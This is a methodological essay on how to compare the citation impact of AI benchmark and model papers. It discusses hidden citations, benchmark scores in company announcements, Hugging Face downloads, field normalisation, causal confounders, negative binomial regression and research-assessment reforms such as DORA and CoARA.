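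Stanford HAI's yearly lists of the 100 most-cited AI papers are long enough for a better count. The *AI Index* breaks them down by country, and someone could also sort them by type of contribution. Even then, the number of model papers on the list would not show how often model papers reach it. That requires dividing by the number of model papers published:

chance of reaching the list = papers of that type on the list / papers of that type published.

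Suppose 30 of the 100 papers present models and 10 present benchmarks. If AI researchers published 27 benchmark papers for every 7 model papers, the ratio of datasets to models at EMNLP, a model paper would be nearly 12 times as likely as a benchmark paper to reach the list. If the ratio matched that of the two registries, a model paper would be only 1.8 times as likely.

Either figure would still describe only the chance of exceptional success, which can be a poor guide to how often typical papers are cited, as in the software comparison.

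Comparing conference tracks avoids looking only at successful papers, because each track includes every accepted paper. NeurIPS set up a separate track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021, so one could compare its papers with main-track papers from the same year. Nobody seems to have published citation counts for the two tracks, although they would be fairly easy to collect.

Such a comparison would still not isolate benchmark papers, because the new track also accepts papers that introduce only a dataset. NeurIPS (2021) classified 55% of the 174 papers accepted in the track's first year as introducing only datasets, 20% as introducing only benchmarks and 25% as introducing both. In 2025, according to NeurIPS, 84% of the accepted papers introduced new datasets as part of a benchmark or another contribution to evaluation, so that year's papers may be closer to benchmark papers than those from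 2021.

The main track is an even worse proxy for model papers, because it also contains theory, algorithms and experiments. NeurIPS has allowed authors to submit datasets and benchmarks to it too. If authors send their most promising benchmarks there, the separate track will make benchmarks look less successful than they are.

Many papers also belong to more than one type. Pramanick and colleagues (2025) found in *The Nature of NLP* that the average paper on language processing now makes more kinds of contribution than ever before. A team may release a model together with a new benchmark, and later authors may cite the paper for either. Counting such papers under both types brings the average citation counts of the two types closer together, while excluding them may remove some of the most ambitious work.

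### Code, computing power and industry

Any citation gap between benchmark and model papers might come from some other difference between them, such as whether their code is public. In the safety research that Chu and colleagues studied, 87% of benchmark papers had a public code repository, compared with 44% of other papers. If releasing code doubled a paper's citations, this difference alone would give benchmark papers a 30% higher average citation count.

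It is uncertain whether code has such an effect. Chu and colleagues tried to run the code of all the benchmarks. Papers with code that ran had significantly more citations per day than papers with no accessible code, but this compares about 21 papers with about seven. Measures of code quality and maintenance were not significantly related to citations.

Well-known authors could explain part of the result. The highest h-index among a benchmark's authors correlated at 0.73 with its citation count, far above any correlation Chu and colleagues found for code. Experienced teams may be better at writing code that runs, and may also attract more readers and choose better problems.

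Researchers need a benchmark's data, and usually its code, to run it. Releasing code may therefore mediate the effect of contribution type on citations. If so, comparing only benchmarks and models with equally good code would remove part of the difference being measured.

Model papers could have a citation advantage because training a large model takes far more computing power than writing a set of test questions. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) collected 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing between 2020 and 2025. They used a language model to extract the type and number of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in AI) each paper reported. They calculated each paper's computing capability by multiplying the number of chips by the maximum speed of each, using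 the largest configuration in the paper.

The citation analysis covered 2,194 papers from 2020 to 2023 that reported both the type and the number of chips. It compared papers on the same topic from the same conference and year, and adjusted for team size and the number of organisations. A paper with ten times the computing capability ranked 3.5 percentile points higher in citations among papers on its topic from the same year (95% confidence interval: 1.3 to 5.8). Adding capability to the statistical model explained only 0.4% more of the variation in rank. With percentiles from OpenAlex, which uses a different reference set, the difference was 1.3 points and not statistically significant.

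Ten times the computing capability was associated with 61% more citations on average, but with only 19% more when Chen and colleagues analysed the logarithm of the count, which gives less weight to the most-cited papers. This suggests that computing power matters mostly for a paper's chance of being highly cited. Among papers in the top fifth for computing capability, 14.5% were in the most-cited tenth for their conference and year, compared with 9.1% of the rest.

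If these estimates held for a model paper that used 100 times the computing capability of a benchmark paper, the model paper would have 2.6 times as many citations on average. It would have only 1.4 times as many on the logarithmic measure, and would rank about 7 percentile points higher. Computing power, or something correlated with it, could therefore make the mean citation counts of model and benchmark papers differ widely even if typical papers of each type had fairly similar counts.

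The estimates do not show that more chips cause more citations. Chen and colleagues did not separate papers by type of contribution, so some of the extra citations of high-capability papers may come from their being model papers. If so, the calculation would be circular, because it would explain the citation advantage of model papers by that same advantage. The measure also covers only the hardware that authors report, not how long they ran it or the computing behind commercial models they used over the internet.

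The authors' prominence seems to explain only a little of the association. In a slightly smaller sample, the difference associated with a tenfold increase in capability fell from 3.1 to 2.7 percentile points when Chen and colleagues adjusted for the authors' earlier citations, the team's experience and the visibility of their institutions. It hardly changed when they also adjusted for whether the authors had released materials such as code or data.

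Large companies have the most computing power, and the papers they fund may be cited more for other reasons, such as publicity. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that such papers have higher citation impact, but this could explain a lead for models only if companies fund a larger share of model papers than of benchmark papers. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* attributed to industry five of the seven new models (71%) and 16 of the 27 new datasets (59%) at EMNLP 2022. With only seven models, this difference could easily be due to chance. Industry funding would explain little of a citation gap between these two groups, though it might explain more for the largest models.

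There is not yet enough evidence for a general answer, but most of the data needed already exist. A comparison of ranks would need about 310 papers of each type to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one Chu and colleagues observed. If 7% of the papers that Chen and colleagues collected introduce models, as at EMNLP, the collection includes about 970 model papers, and probably several times as many dataset papers. Chen and colleagues have already sorted the papers by year and topic, so the main remaining task is to identify which ones introduce benchmarks or models. The result would apply to conference papers and might not hold for the most famous models, because companies such as OpenAI mostly publish through their own channels.

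## How much use of models and benchmarks leaves no citation?

Even a perfect comparison of citations to benchmark and model papers would miss every use that doesn't end up in a reference list. An author may name a benchmark without citing its paper, take scores from a public leaderboard, or run 20 benchmarks through one testing suite and cite only the suite. A company may report a score in a blog post, which citation databases don't normally index, or use a downloaded model in a product and publish nothing. Some commercial models have no paper to cite.

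If researchers use a benchmark without citing its paper, the paper's citation count is too low. A benchmark or model without a paper drops out of comparisons of citation counts, so the average for its type covers only those with papers.

In principle, researchers should cite what they use. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), for example, includes a checklist with an instruction to cite the original paper for any dataset or code package. Measuring how often researchers do this is harder, because it requires searching the text of papers as well as their reference lists.

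### Names without references

The most detailed evidence comes from physics. In *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023) searched the full text of about 708,000 physics papers on arXiv for hidden citations, which are clear mentions of a discovery in papers that do not cite the work that introduced it.

The team first had to work out which phrases stand for which papers. They took the 9,999 papers that arXiv physicists cited most and collected the three phrases before each citation. A statistical model then sorted these pairs of phrase and paper into 2,000 topics. The team called a phrase a "catchphrase" if at least 95% of its occurrences fell into a single topic, and called a paper a founding paper if it accounted for at least 5% of the pairs in a topic.

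For instance, the phrase "quantum discord", which describes a relation between two parts of a quantum system, occurred 1,919 times, 1,916 of them in the same topic. A 2001 paper accounted for 2,091 (21%) of that topic's 9,742 pairs. Any paper that used the phrase but cited no founding paper counted as a hidden citation. To check the method, two specialists each named the founding papers for ten topics, and the method had found 18 of their 20 choices.

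Hidden citations made up 34.6% of the papers that mentioned or cited quantum discord. The share was 65.8% for AdS/CFT, a proposed link between gravity and quantum field theory, and 52.3% for BOSS, a survey that maps galaxies. Across all topics, founding papers had on average 0.98 hidden citations for each recorded one. Meng and colleagues call the figures for single papers provisional because they had to use a formula to divide each topic's hidden citations among its founding papers.

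A few extreme cases raise that average. The 1981 paper on cosmic inflation had 8.8 times as many hidden citations as recorded ones, and counting them moved it from eighth to first place. Most of the top 100 founding papers fell in rank. Meng says in Physics World's *‘Hidden’ citations conceal the true impact of scientific research* (2024) that citation ranks "don't really mean anything" without hidden citations. But the team looked for founding papers only among the most-cited papers, so their results show at most that citation counts rank famous papers poorly.

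A mention may also reflect little influence. Someone who refers to cosmic inflation in an introduction may have drawn little from the 1981 paper, although the same is true of many formal citations.

The chance that a paper mentioning a topic also cites its founding work fell by about 20% over 20 years. It was also lower for topics with more mentions (correlation −0.61). Meng and colleagues attribute this to the topics' success, since authors feel less need to cite what everybody knows. However, part of the correlation may be arithmetic, because the share of papers that cite the founding work is calculated by dividing by the number of mentions.

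Much of the missing credit goes to later work. In three of the four topics the team examined most closely, about 60% of hidden citations came from papers that cited a later work, such as a review, that itself cites a founding paper. A benchmark can lose citations in the same way when authors cite only a suite that includes it. If 1,000 papers run a suite of 20 benchmarks, and one in ten cites all 20 original papers while the rest cite only the suite, each benchmark gets 100 citations from 1,000 uses.

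Meng and colleagues found similar patterns in computer science. Their 206 topics there included generative adversarial networks, a method for training models to produce realistic images. But the texts they studied end in January 2019, and their method discards single words, so it would miss ImageNet and many other benchmarks and models with one-word names. The ratio of about one to one in physics is not an estimate for today's AI research.

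Many papers cited the founding papers of the astronomical survey BOSS without naming the survey, often to support a general concept in astronomy. The same happened with a software package for analysing RNA. A dataset's citation count can therefore include authors who never used the data, and it can also leave out some of its users.

*Quantifying the Impact of Biobanks and Cohort Studies* (2024) reports a much larger undercount for biobanks, which store biological samples and health data for many researchers to use. It looked for hidden citations, meaning articles that mentioned any of 500 biobanks in the title, abstract or acknowledgements without citing the paper that described it. On average, a biobank's scientific reach was 13 times its citation count. If this figure is an average of each biobank's ratio, a few biobanks with hardly any citations could have raised it considerably. The Generation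 R Study had only 108 hidden citations.

### Benchmark scores in company announcements

AI companies now present much of the evidence about their models in press releases and blog posts. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) records every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025.

They found 231 benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in the announcement of just one model. The most common, AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the releases they analysed, the tenth most common in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%.

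AIME 2025, the test that AI developers featured most in 2025, is a set of problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. No paper introduces it as a benchmark, so it would be missing from any ranking of benchmark papers. *benchmarking cultures 25*, the data set behind the study, lists no paper for at least four of the 15 most popular benchmarks, including AIME 2025, AIME 2024, another mathematics competition called HMMT 2025, and a programming test called Aider Polyglot. Of the first 100 benchmarks in alphabetical order, 10 have no listed paper, and four more have a blog post, a company page or a code repository as their source.

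Even when a benchmark has a paper, its citations may not show which version people used. For example, three versions of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, share one paper. A developer can also use the content of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while naming only its translation, MMMLU, which is one of the most popular benchmarks in the announcements.

Counting announcements as citations would change the totals very little, since a benchmark that appeared in all 139 announcements would gain only 139 citations. But an announcement may matter more than a citation. Baack and colleagues argue that announcements now largely define the state of the art for researchers and the public. If they are right, the benchmarks used in a major release affect which tests other researchers try to do well on.

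Announcements have their own biases as a measure of impact. Developers choose which results to publicise, and they had created or helped create 36 of the benchmarks they used to report their own models' scores. None of the 231 benchmarks tested for social bias or resistance to prompt injection, because developers usually report such results in separate documents called model cards. A count of announcements would therefore show almost no impact for safety benchmarks.

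How often announcements use a benchmark is also a poor guide to its quality. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. More than 60% of the benchmark's appearances in the announcements came after this estimate.

### Models without papers

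Companies produce most notable models but few of the most-cited papers. Stanford HAI attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to industry, one to academia, five to industry-academia collaborations and two to others. Industry produced 17 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2021, 19 in 2022 and 6 in 2024.

These figures exclude some papers with company authors. Google alone contributed to seven papers on the 2024 list, more than the total for industry, so some of its papers must be counted in a separate category for joint work. Industry's total could therefore fall if companies collaborated more with universities, even if their researchers wrote just as many highly cited papers.

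Part of the contrast comes from comparing different activities. Universities publish most AI papers, whether or not they build leading models. In 2024, academia produced 68.1% of AI publications and industry 11.5%. If industry's papers were as likely as any others to reach the top 100, it would have had 11 or 12 of them, assuming both counts treat joint papers in the same way. Industry had six, which is low, but chance could just about explain the difference.

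The remaining difference is at least partly due to what citation lists leave out. OpenAlex can rank a model's paper only if it has a record of that paper. A model that a company describes only in a blog post is missing from the list, however many researchers use it. The research organisation Epoch AI compiles its list of notable models by hand and can include a model for its performance or historical significance. It also uses high citation rates as a criterion, so its list is not fully independent of citations.

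The way a company releases a model does not determine whether it publishes a paper. In 2025, 45 of the 95 notable models were available through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model without downloading it. Across all 95, the developers of 80 models did not release the training code. They could still publish technical reports, but such secrecy limits what a paper can contain and how much others can build on it.

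Studies of how scientists use AI can also miss uses that leave no citation. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) started from Epoch AI's data on 2,100 models released up to 2024 and collected the papers that cite them. This method would miss a biology paper that names a commercial model in its methods section but gives no reference.

### Downloads, stars, patents and awards

Other records capture some of the use that citations miss. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SCIIMPACT*, combined seven of them to test whether language models can tell which of two papers or projects had more impact:

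| Dimension | Measure |
|---|---|
| Citations | Citations in OpenAlex up to mid-2025 |
| Awards | Best-paper awards and Nobel Prizes |
| Patents | References to the paper in patents |
| Media | News and social media mentions |
| Code | GitHub stars |
| Datasets | Hugging Face downloads |
| Models | Hugging Face downloads |

Download counts on Hugging Face, a website where people share models and datasets, come closest to measuring use, including use by companies that never publish. But one download can lead to anything from a quick look to a product with millions of customers, and an automated system may download the same file every day. The page for *benchmarking cultures 25* shows 360 downloads in a month, which could come from 360 people or from 12 scripts that each downloaded it daily.

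*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) provides a cleaned version of the model download data, which Stanford HAI uses and describes as less noisy than raw counts. It covers the 200 most-downloaded models of each week from March 2020 to August 2025, which together account for 49.6% of downloads after cleaning. The remaining downloads are spread over less popular models, so these data cannot show how many downloads a typical model gets.

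Downloads also depend on which tasks are popular. Audio models and models that classify text or turn it into numbers for searching fell from about 68% of downloads in 2022 to less than 6% in 2025, while text generation rose from 11% to 42%. A model's total therefore depends on its type and age, just as a paper's citations depend on its field and year. If other users upload converted copies of a model, its downloads may be split between several pages. A model available only through an API has no downloads.

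A benchmark's download count does not show whether people used the data to test models or to train them. Hugging Face is also only one of several hosts. NeurIPS found that over 80% of the papers accepted to its 2025 datasets and benchmarks track had their data on a few large platforms, including Hugging Face, Kaggle, Dataverse and OpenML. Another 13% used self-hosting or custom solutions.

GitHub stars show that people noticed a project, but not that they ran its code. Of about 5.6 million AI projects on GitHub in 2025, only 206,880, or 3.7%, had at least ten stars. Zhu and colleagues exclude the rest, so their data describe relatively successful projects. They compare citations only between papers from the same year but mention no such rule for stars or downloads. Without one, older projects would have an advantage. Stars can also understate interest among developers in China, many of whom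 use other sites.

Patents can reveal commercial uses that research papers do not mention, but only when a company seeks a patent and cites the relevant paper. Patents also take years to appear, and citation habits differ between countries. American patents received 52% of the citations between AI patents from 2010 to 2024, although the United States accounted for 12% of the AI patents granted in 2024. Inventors everywhere tend to cite patents from their own country. Citations from patents to papers could have a similar bias.

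Awards are too rare to measure the impact of most papers. Conferences usually announce best-paper awards within months of accepting the papers, so the awards reflect a committee's expectations rather than later use. Nobel Prizes often come decades after the work. Media mentions are quick and plentiful, but they measure publicity, which a large company can generate more easily than a university group.

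The seven measures are not independent. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier findings that papers mentioned in patents or the media are 5 to 18 times as likely to become high-impact as a random paper. Adding the measures could therefore count the same popularity several times, and would require deciding how many stars are worth one citation.

### Does the undercount favour models or benchmarks?

Nobody seems to have measured whether uncited use is more common for benchmarks or for models, and the answer could reverse a comparison. If authors cite a fixed share of uses, then

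number of uses = citations / share of uses that authors cite.

Suppose model papers average 60 citations and benchmark papers 30. If half of benchmark uses but only a fifth of model uses lead to a citation, models average 300 uses and benchmarks 60. If instead a fifth of benchmark uses and half of model uses lead to a citation, models average 120 uses and benchmarks 150.

Citations may undercount the use of models more than the use of benchmarks. A popular model can serve millions of people who write no papers, while only people who evaluate AI systems need to run a benchmark. Researchers may also use language models to write code or edit text without thinking of them as something to cite. The checklist described above includes a question about whether authors have credited the owners of models, but its instruction to cite the original paper mentions only datasets and code packages.

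However, much of this use, such as a shop using a model to answer customers' questions, has no impact on research. Leaving out such cases removes much of the models' apparent disadvantage. Some uncited uses of benchmarks, on the other hand, do affect research. Developers announce only selected results, and they probably run many more benchmarks internally to decide how to improve their next model.

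The impact of datasets and benchmarks is also hard to measure because, as NeurIPS points out, it depends on the research they make possible. A benchmark that exposes a neglected problem can redirect a field even if most researchers who then work on the problem never run the benchmark. Neither citations nor downloads would fully record that effect.

The undercount within research papers would be easier to measure. One could take a random sample of recent AI papers, search their full text for the names of benchmarks and models, and check whether each reference list includes the corresponding papers. Unlike the physics study, this one would have to include single-word names and count separately the models and benchmarks that have no paper.

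## How can papers of different age, field and type be compared fairly?

What an analyst should adjust for depends on the question. Someone who asks which of two papers has influenced more research may need a different calculation from someone who asks which did better than similar papers, and they may rightly get opposite answers. A fair comparison takes six steps:

1. State the question, including what counts as impact.
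2. Take every count from one database on one date, and add up the citations to all versions of each paper.
3. Choose a citation window, and start it when each paper first became public.
4. Build a comparison set for each paper, such as all papers from the same subfield and the same quarter of the year.
5. Report the paper's citation percentile within that set, with a range that shows how uncertain it is.
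6. Read a random sample of the passages that cite the paper.

Analysts should settle the first four steps before they look at any counts, because anyone who tries ten comparison sets can usually find one that makes a favourite paper look good. The Leiden Manifesto (Hicks, Wouters and three colleagues, 2015), a list of ten principles for evaluating research, similarly calls for evaluators to state the rules for their databases clearly and in advance.

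The citation gap between types of paper can depend on how long after publication citations are counted. *The citation disadvantage of clinical research* (2019) placed papers on a scale from basic to clinical. Three years after publication, the most basic group averaged 2.0 times as many citations as a more clinical group, but after 15 years the ratio was 1.6. Reporting citations over both a short and a long period would show such a change.

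### Three invented papers

An analyst comparing a 2022 language-model release, a 2024 language benchmark and a 2022 method from a small subfield could use two scores. The field-year score, which is the usual normalised citation score, divides a paper's citation count by the mean for all papers in the same field and year. The type-adjusted score divides the count by the mean for papers of the same type in that field and year.

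| Paper | Citations | Field-year mean | Field-year score | Mean for its type | Type-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model release, 2022 | 2,400 | 60 | 40 | 120 | 20 |
| Benchmark, 2024 | 600 | 20 | 30 | 15 | 40 |
| Method, 2022 | 120 | 6 | 20 | 6 | 20 |

The model has 20 times as many citations as the method, but its field-year score is only twice as high. In this example, models average twice their field's mean and benchmarks average three quarters of it, so adjusting for type removes the rest of the model's lead and puts the benchmark first. The real ratios are unknown, so the example doesn't show which type usually does better.

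Both sets of scores are correct. A committee that wants to honour the best benchmark of the year should compare benchmarks with benchmarks. A funder choosing between paying for models and paying for benchmarks can't use the type-adjusted scores, because the adjustment makes the average score 1 for every type.

### Confounds and mediators

Traag and Waltman (2022), in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, point out that normalising by field controls for field, as adding field to a regression does. The usual rules about what to control for therefore also apply to normalised scores. An analyst should adjust for a confounder, but not for a mediator when measuring the total effect.

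Age is a confound in the example, because the model's two extra years are not an achievement of its authors.

Type is harder to classify. If models get twice as many citations because twice as many researchers build on them, use is a mediator between type and citations, and dividing by 120 instead of 60 would hide real impact. But if the extra citations come from company publicity, or from a habit of naming well-known models in introductions, dividing by 120 removes a difference that isn't impact.

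Both explanations are probably partly true, which suggests a partial adjustment:

score = c / (m × rˢ).

Here c is the paper's citation count, m is the field-year mean, and r is the mean for the type divided by m, which is 2 for models and 0.75 for benchmarks. The exponent s is the share of the difference between types that does not reflect impact, measured on a logarithmic scale. Setting s to 0 gives the field-year scores, and setting it to 1 gives the type-adjusted scores. If s is 0.5, the model scores 28 and the benchmark 35. The two scores are equal when s is about 0.29, so the model ranks first only if more than about 71% of the difference reflects impact. This assumes s is the same for both types.

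Citation counts also need adjusting for field. A field's size does not by itself change its average count, but averages still differ between fields, and the right adjustment depends on why. Short reference lists and gaps in the database lower a field's average without lowering its impact, so an analyst should correct for them. Citations from other fields, however, may reflect real influence. If the small subfield averages only six citations because few outsiders find its work useful, dividing its papers' counts by six hides their limited influence on other fields.

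Field size itself matters for the most successful papers, because a large field has more researchers who might use them. Those extra users should count when measuring how many researchers a paper has affected, but not when judging how well its authors did with the audience they had.

The effect of a paper's type on its citations is also hard to define. Traag and Waltman raise this problem for interdisciplinary papers, asking whether one could make a paper less interdisciplinary without also changing its topic, style and analysis. Similarly, if a benchmark paper had presented a model instead, it would hardly be the same paper. A more definite question is how citations would differ if the same team spent a year on a model instead of a benchmark. The effect would then include any extra computing power or publicity that came with the model.

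Adjusting for every available variable can bias a comparison. Traag and Waltman criticise this approach, which the statistician Richard McElreath calls "causal salad". One problem is that some variables are colliders, which means that two other variables affect them. Controlling for a collider can create an association that has no causal basis. *Utilising structural causal models to improve the study of science* (2024) gives an example in which sharing data makes research more reproducible. An analyst who looks only at published studies wrongly finds the opposite, because this controls for publication, which is a collider.

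Conference acceptance could also bias a comparison of models and benchmarks. If reviewers accept ordinary models but only outstanding benchmarks, the accepted benchmarks will be better on average than the accepted models. Comparing papers from one conference would then make benchmarks as a type look more influential than they are.

### What the citing passages can add

Nobody knows the value of s, but the passages that cite a paper provide some evidence. In *Viewing Citation Analysis Through the Lens of Citation Justice*, Smith (2026) recalls her 1980 study of citations to "As We May Think", Vannevar Bush's 1945 essay about future machines for storing and finding information. Many of the citing documents mentioned the essay only in passing.

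Suppose the analyst reads 50 random citing passages for the model and 50 for the benchmark, and finds that 10 of the model's and 30 of the benchmark's describe actual use. If these shares hold for all their citations, about 480 papers used the model and 360 used the benchmark. But the 95% confidence intervals run from about 270 to 790 for the model and from 280 to 430 for the benchmark, so the analyst can't be sure that more papers used the model, even though it has four times as many citations. Reading 200 passages for each would roughly halve the width of the intervals.

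The analyst should decide what counts as use before reading the passages. Ideally, a second person should classify the same passages without knowing the analyst's answers.

### How large should a comparison set be?

Matching papers more closely by age, field and type leaves fewer papers in the comparison set, and small sets make scores unstable. If a paper's score is its citation count divided by the set's mean, and the set includes the paper itself, the score can't exceed the number of papers in the set. In a set of 20, a paper could score 20 only if nobody had cited any of the other 19.

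Suppose the method's subfield published 50 papers in 2022, and they received 300 citations in total, 120 of them to the method. The other 49 papers then average 3.7 citations. Leaving the method out of the average it is compared with raises its score from 20 to 33. If the benchmark's set has 2,000 papers, leaving out the benchmark raises its score only from 30 to 30.4. The method therefore moves from third place to second on the field-year scores.

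A single other paper can change the score just as much, as in the earlier set of ten papers. If the database moved a paper with 300 citations into the subfield, the method paper's original score would fall from 20 to about 10, but its percentile would fall only from 100% to 98%.

Percentiles from small sets are uncertain too. If the analyst treats the other 49 papers as a sample of what such a subfield might produce, and none has more citations than the method, the analyst can be 95% confident only that the method is in the top 6%. If 10 of 5,000 papers have more citations than the model, its percentile is 99.8%, with a 95% interval from about 99.6% to 99.9%. These ranges don't include the uncertainty about which comparison set is right, so it helps to repeat the calculation with two or three reasonable sets and show all the results.

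Averages for groups need even more papers. DORA, which promotes reform of research assessment, advises in its *Guidance on the responsible use of quantitative indicators in research assessment* (2024) using field-weighted citation impact only for large collections, typically of thousands of papers, and reporting it to at most one decimal place.

The lognormal distribution used earlier, with σ² = 1.3, supports this advice. Under that distribution, the standard error of the average score for n papers is about 1.6/√n. A group of 100 papers with a true average of 1 could easily have an average score anywhere from 0.7 to 1.3, while the average for 4,000 papers would usually be within about 0.05 of the true value.

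### Matching papers

An analyst can compare types of paper by matching each model paper with a benchmark paper from the same subfield and quarter, written by a team of similar size and experience. The matched characteristics then can't explain the difference in citations within each pair. The analyst should match only on characteristics fixed before publication, because later ones, such as downloads, may be part of how a model gains its impact.

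Exact matches become harder to find as more characteristics are included. Ten subfields, twelve quarters, three team sizes and four levels of experience make 1,440 combinations, more than the estimated 970 model papers in the conference collection described earlier. A propensity score reduces the characteristics to one number, the probability that a paper with those characteristics belongs to a given group. The analyst can then match papers with similar probabilities, or weight each paper by one divided by its probability of belonging to its actual group.

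Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2019), in *Should citations be field-normalized in evaluative bibliometrics?*, illustrate the weighting with ten invented papers. Five papers in field 1 average 60 citations and five in field 2 average 90. But papers with one author average 50 citations in both fields, and papers with five authors average 100 in both. Field 1 has four single-author papers and one five-author paper, while field 2 has the reverse. A single-author paper therefore has a probability of 0.8 of being in field 1, and gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 if it is. The lone five-author paper in field 1 gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. The weighted average for field 1 is

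(1.25 × (40 + 60 + 40 + 60) + 5 × 100) / 10 = 75.

Field 2 also averages 75, so the whole gap of 30 citations came from the number of authors.

Weighting articles by their characteristics narrowed the differences between real fields but did not remove them. Bornmann and colleagues weighted 308,231 articles from 2000 to 2005 in ten fields, using characteristics such as length, number of authors, number of references and the journal's impact factor. The field averages ranged from 4.2 to 42.2 citations before weighting and from 18.4 to 40.7 afterwards. Artificial intelligence rose from 23.2 to 40.7, while immunology fell from 42.2 to 31.7. Bornmann and colleagues conclude that these characteristics cannot replace normalisation by field.

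Bornmann and colleagues' estimates are hard to interpret as the pure effect of field, because some of the paper characteristics they adjust for may be mediators. For example, a field's customs influence how many references its authors give and which journals they publish in. The weights can also be extreme. Bornmann and colleagues raised probabilities of zero to 0.001, which gives a paper a weight of 1,000. One highly cited paper with that weight could change a field's average considerably.

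When too few papers match, a simpler option is to show a paper's raw citation count beside the counts of a few similar papers, perhaps ten, so that readers can compare them without relying on a score. Bornmann and colleagues mention this approach for comparing researchers with their peers, but add that it hardly works for people or institutions active in several fields.

### Regression for counts

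Regression can use all the papers, including those without a close match. A common form is

expected citations = T × exp(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …).

T is the exposure time, or how long the paper has been able to collect citations. If x₁ is 1 for model papers and 0 for benchmark papers, exp(b₁) is the ratio of expected citations for a model paper to those for a benchmark paper when the other variables are equal. Feldman and colleagues used the same exponential form, but without T, in their study of preprints. They estimated that papers posted early received 65% more citations, which corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.5, since exp(0.5) is 1.65.

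Multiplying by T assumes that citations arrive at a steady rate, but they don't. If citations built up as in the earlier worked example, and every model paper were four years old and every benchmark paper two, this regression would give model papers a false lead of 26%. *The citation disadvantage of clinical research* avoids the assumption by giving each publication year and each field its own term. For recent AI papers, a term for each quarter would be better. But no regression can separate the effect of type from that of age if all the model papers are older than all the benchmark papers.

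The regression also needs a realistic account of how much counts vary. The Poisson distribution, a standard choice for counts, requires the variance to equal the mean. Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, examined data with a mean of 438 citations and a variance of 504,639. Under a Poisson distribution, the standard deviation would be 21 instead of 710, and trivial differences would look statistically significant. The negative binomial distribution allows for extra variation:

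variance = μ + μ²/φ,

where μ is the expected count and a smaller φ means more variation. Raff's figures imply a φ of about 0.38.

Choosing a better statistical distribution for citation counts does not fix a poorly designed comparison. Raff tested an earlier claim that findings which fail to replicate get more citations. He analysed 139 papers from economics, psychology and social science in one negative binomial regression and found no significant relationship between replication and citations in Google Scholar data. In Semantic Scholar data he found a strong relationship, but there the papers that did replicate got more citations. The two databases' yearly counts agreed closely, so he attributed the conflicting results to pooling fields with different citation rates.

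Raff then gave each field its own rate and modelled citations year by year, leaving out future years. With this model, neither database showed a relationship in the three fields, but papers that replicated got more citations in medicine and, in a separate analysis, in machine learning. His approach suits papers of different ages because each paper contributes data only for the years since it was published.

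Specialists disagree about whether negative binomial regression is the best choice. Thelwall and Wilson (2015), in *Regression for Citation Data*, simulated counts from a lognormal distribution and got better results by adding 1 to each count, taking the logarithm and using ordinary regression. *The discretised lognormal and hooked power law distributions for complete citation data* (2016) cites simulations in which negative binomial regression found non-existent relationships too often. It still describes that method as preferable for data that naturally fit the negative binomial distribution.

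A negative binomial regression estimates the mean citation count, while a regression on logarithms describes more typical papers. *Citations in Software Engineering* (2019) used negative binomial regression for the mean and quantile regression for the median, which were 22.48 and 6 in its data. Estimating both would suit a comparison of model and benchmark papers, since one type could have the higher mean and the other the higher median.

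### The Leiden Manifesto, DORA and CoARA

Three reform efforts recommend that evaluators use such numbers to support expert judgement rather than replace it, but they differ on how much citations can help.

The Leiden Manifesto accepts comparisons across fields if evaluators normalise the counts, and Hicks and Wouters regard percentiles as the most robust way to do so. They also want evaluators to use several indicators, show error bars where possible and let the people under evaluation check the data. In one of their examples, a group of European historians in a psychology department got a relatively low rating because they wrote books instead of articles in journals indexed by the Web of Science. A better calculation would not have corrected this rating, because the historians were judged against the wrong comparison set.

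The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) began at a meeting of cell biologists in 2012 and has more than 25,000 signatories. Its 2024 guidance is stricter than the Leiden Manifesto and advises against using citations to compare researchers in dissimilar fields, partly because disciplines publish different numbers of papers. That is a weak reason to distrust average citation counts, since field size cancels out of them, but other differences between fields do make raw counts misleading.

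CoARA is a coalition of research funders, universities and other organisations. Signatories of its *Agreement on Reforming Research Assessment* (2022) commit to base assessment mainly on qualitative judgement, with peer review at the centre. They also promise to stop relying exclusively on counts of papers, citations or grants to assess quality or impact, and to avoid using university rankings in research assessment. The agreement does not cover the performance of countries, so it does not apply to national totals like those in the *AI Index*.

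CoARA's signatories also agree to recognise many kinds of output, including data, software, models and methods. In hiring or promotion, this favours comparing a benchmark with other benchmarks, so that its author does not lose out just for choosing a type of work that attracts fewer citations.

### Are metrics fairer than unaided judgement?

Supporters of metrics argue that they save time and are more impartial than experts. The record of peer review, including the disagreement between the two NeurIPS committees, gives this argument some support. A citation count reflects the choices of many researchers, most of whom have no stake in the evaluation. Hicks and Wouters partly agree, since they think metrics can be used to challenge biases in peer review. A panel that dismisses a benchmark paper ranked in the top 1% of its comparison set should at least be able to explain why.

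DORA replies that citing a paper is also a choice, which can reflect personal and structural biases. Smith reports that an overwhelming majority of studies have found fewer citations for women's publications than for men's, and that work from richer countries gets more citations than comparable work from poorer ones. Metrics also change behaviour. In the 1990s, Australia based part of its university funding largely on the number of papers published. Hicks and Wouters report that universities published more papers, but in less-cited journals.

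This reply shows that citations are not neutral, but not that unaided judgement is better, because reviewers may share the biases of citing authors. Using both citations and judgement helps most when their errors differ. If fame raises both a paper's citations and reviewers' opinions of it, agreement between the two is weak evidence of merit.

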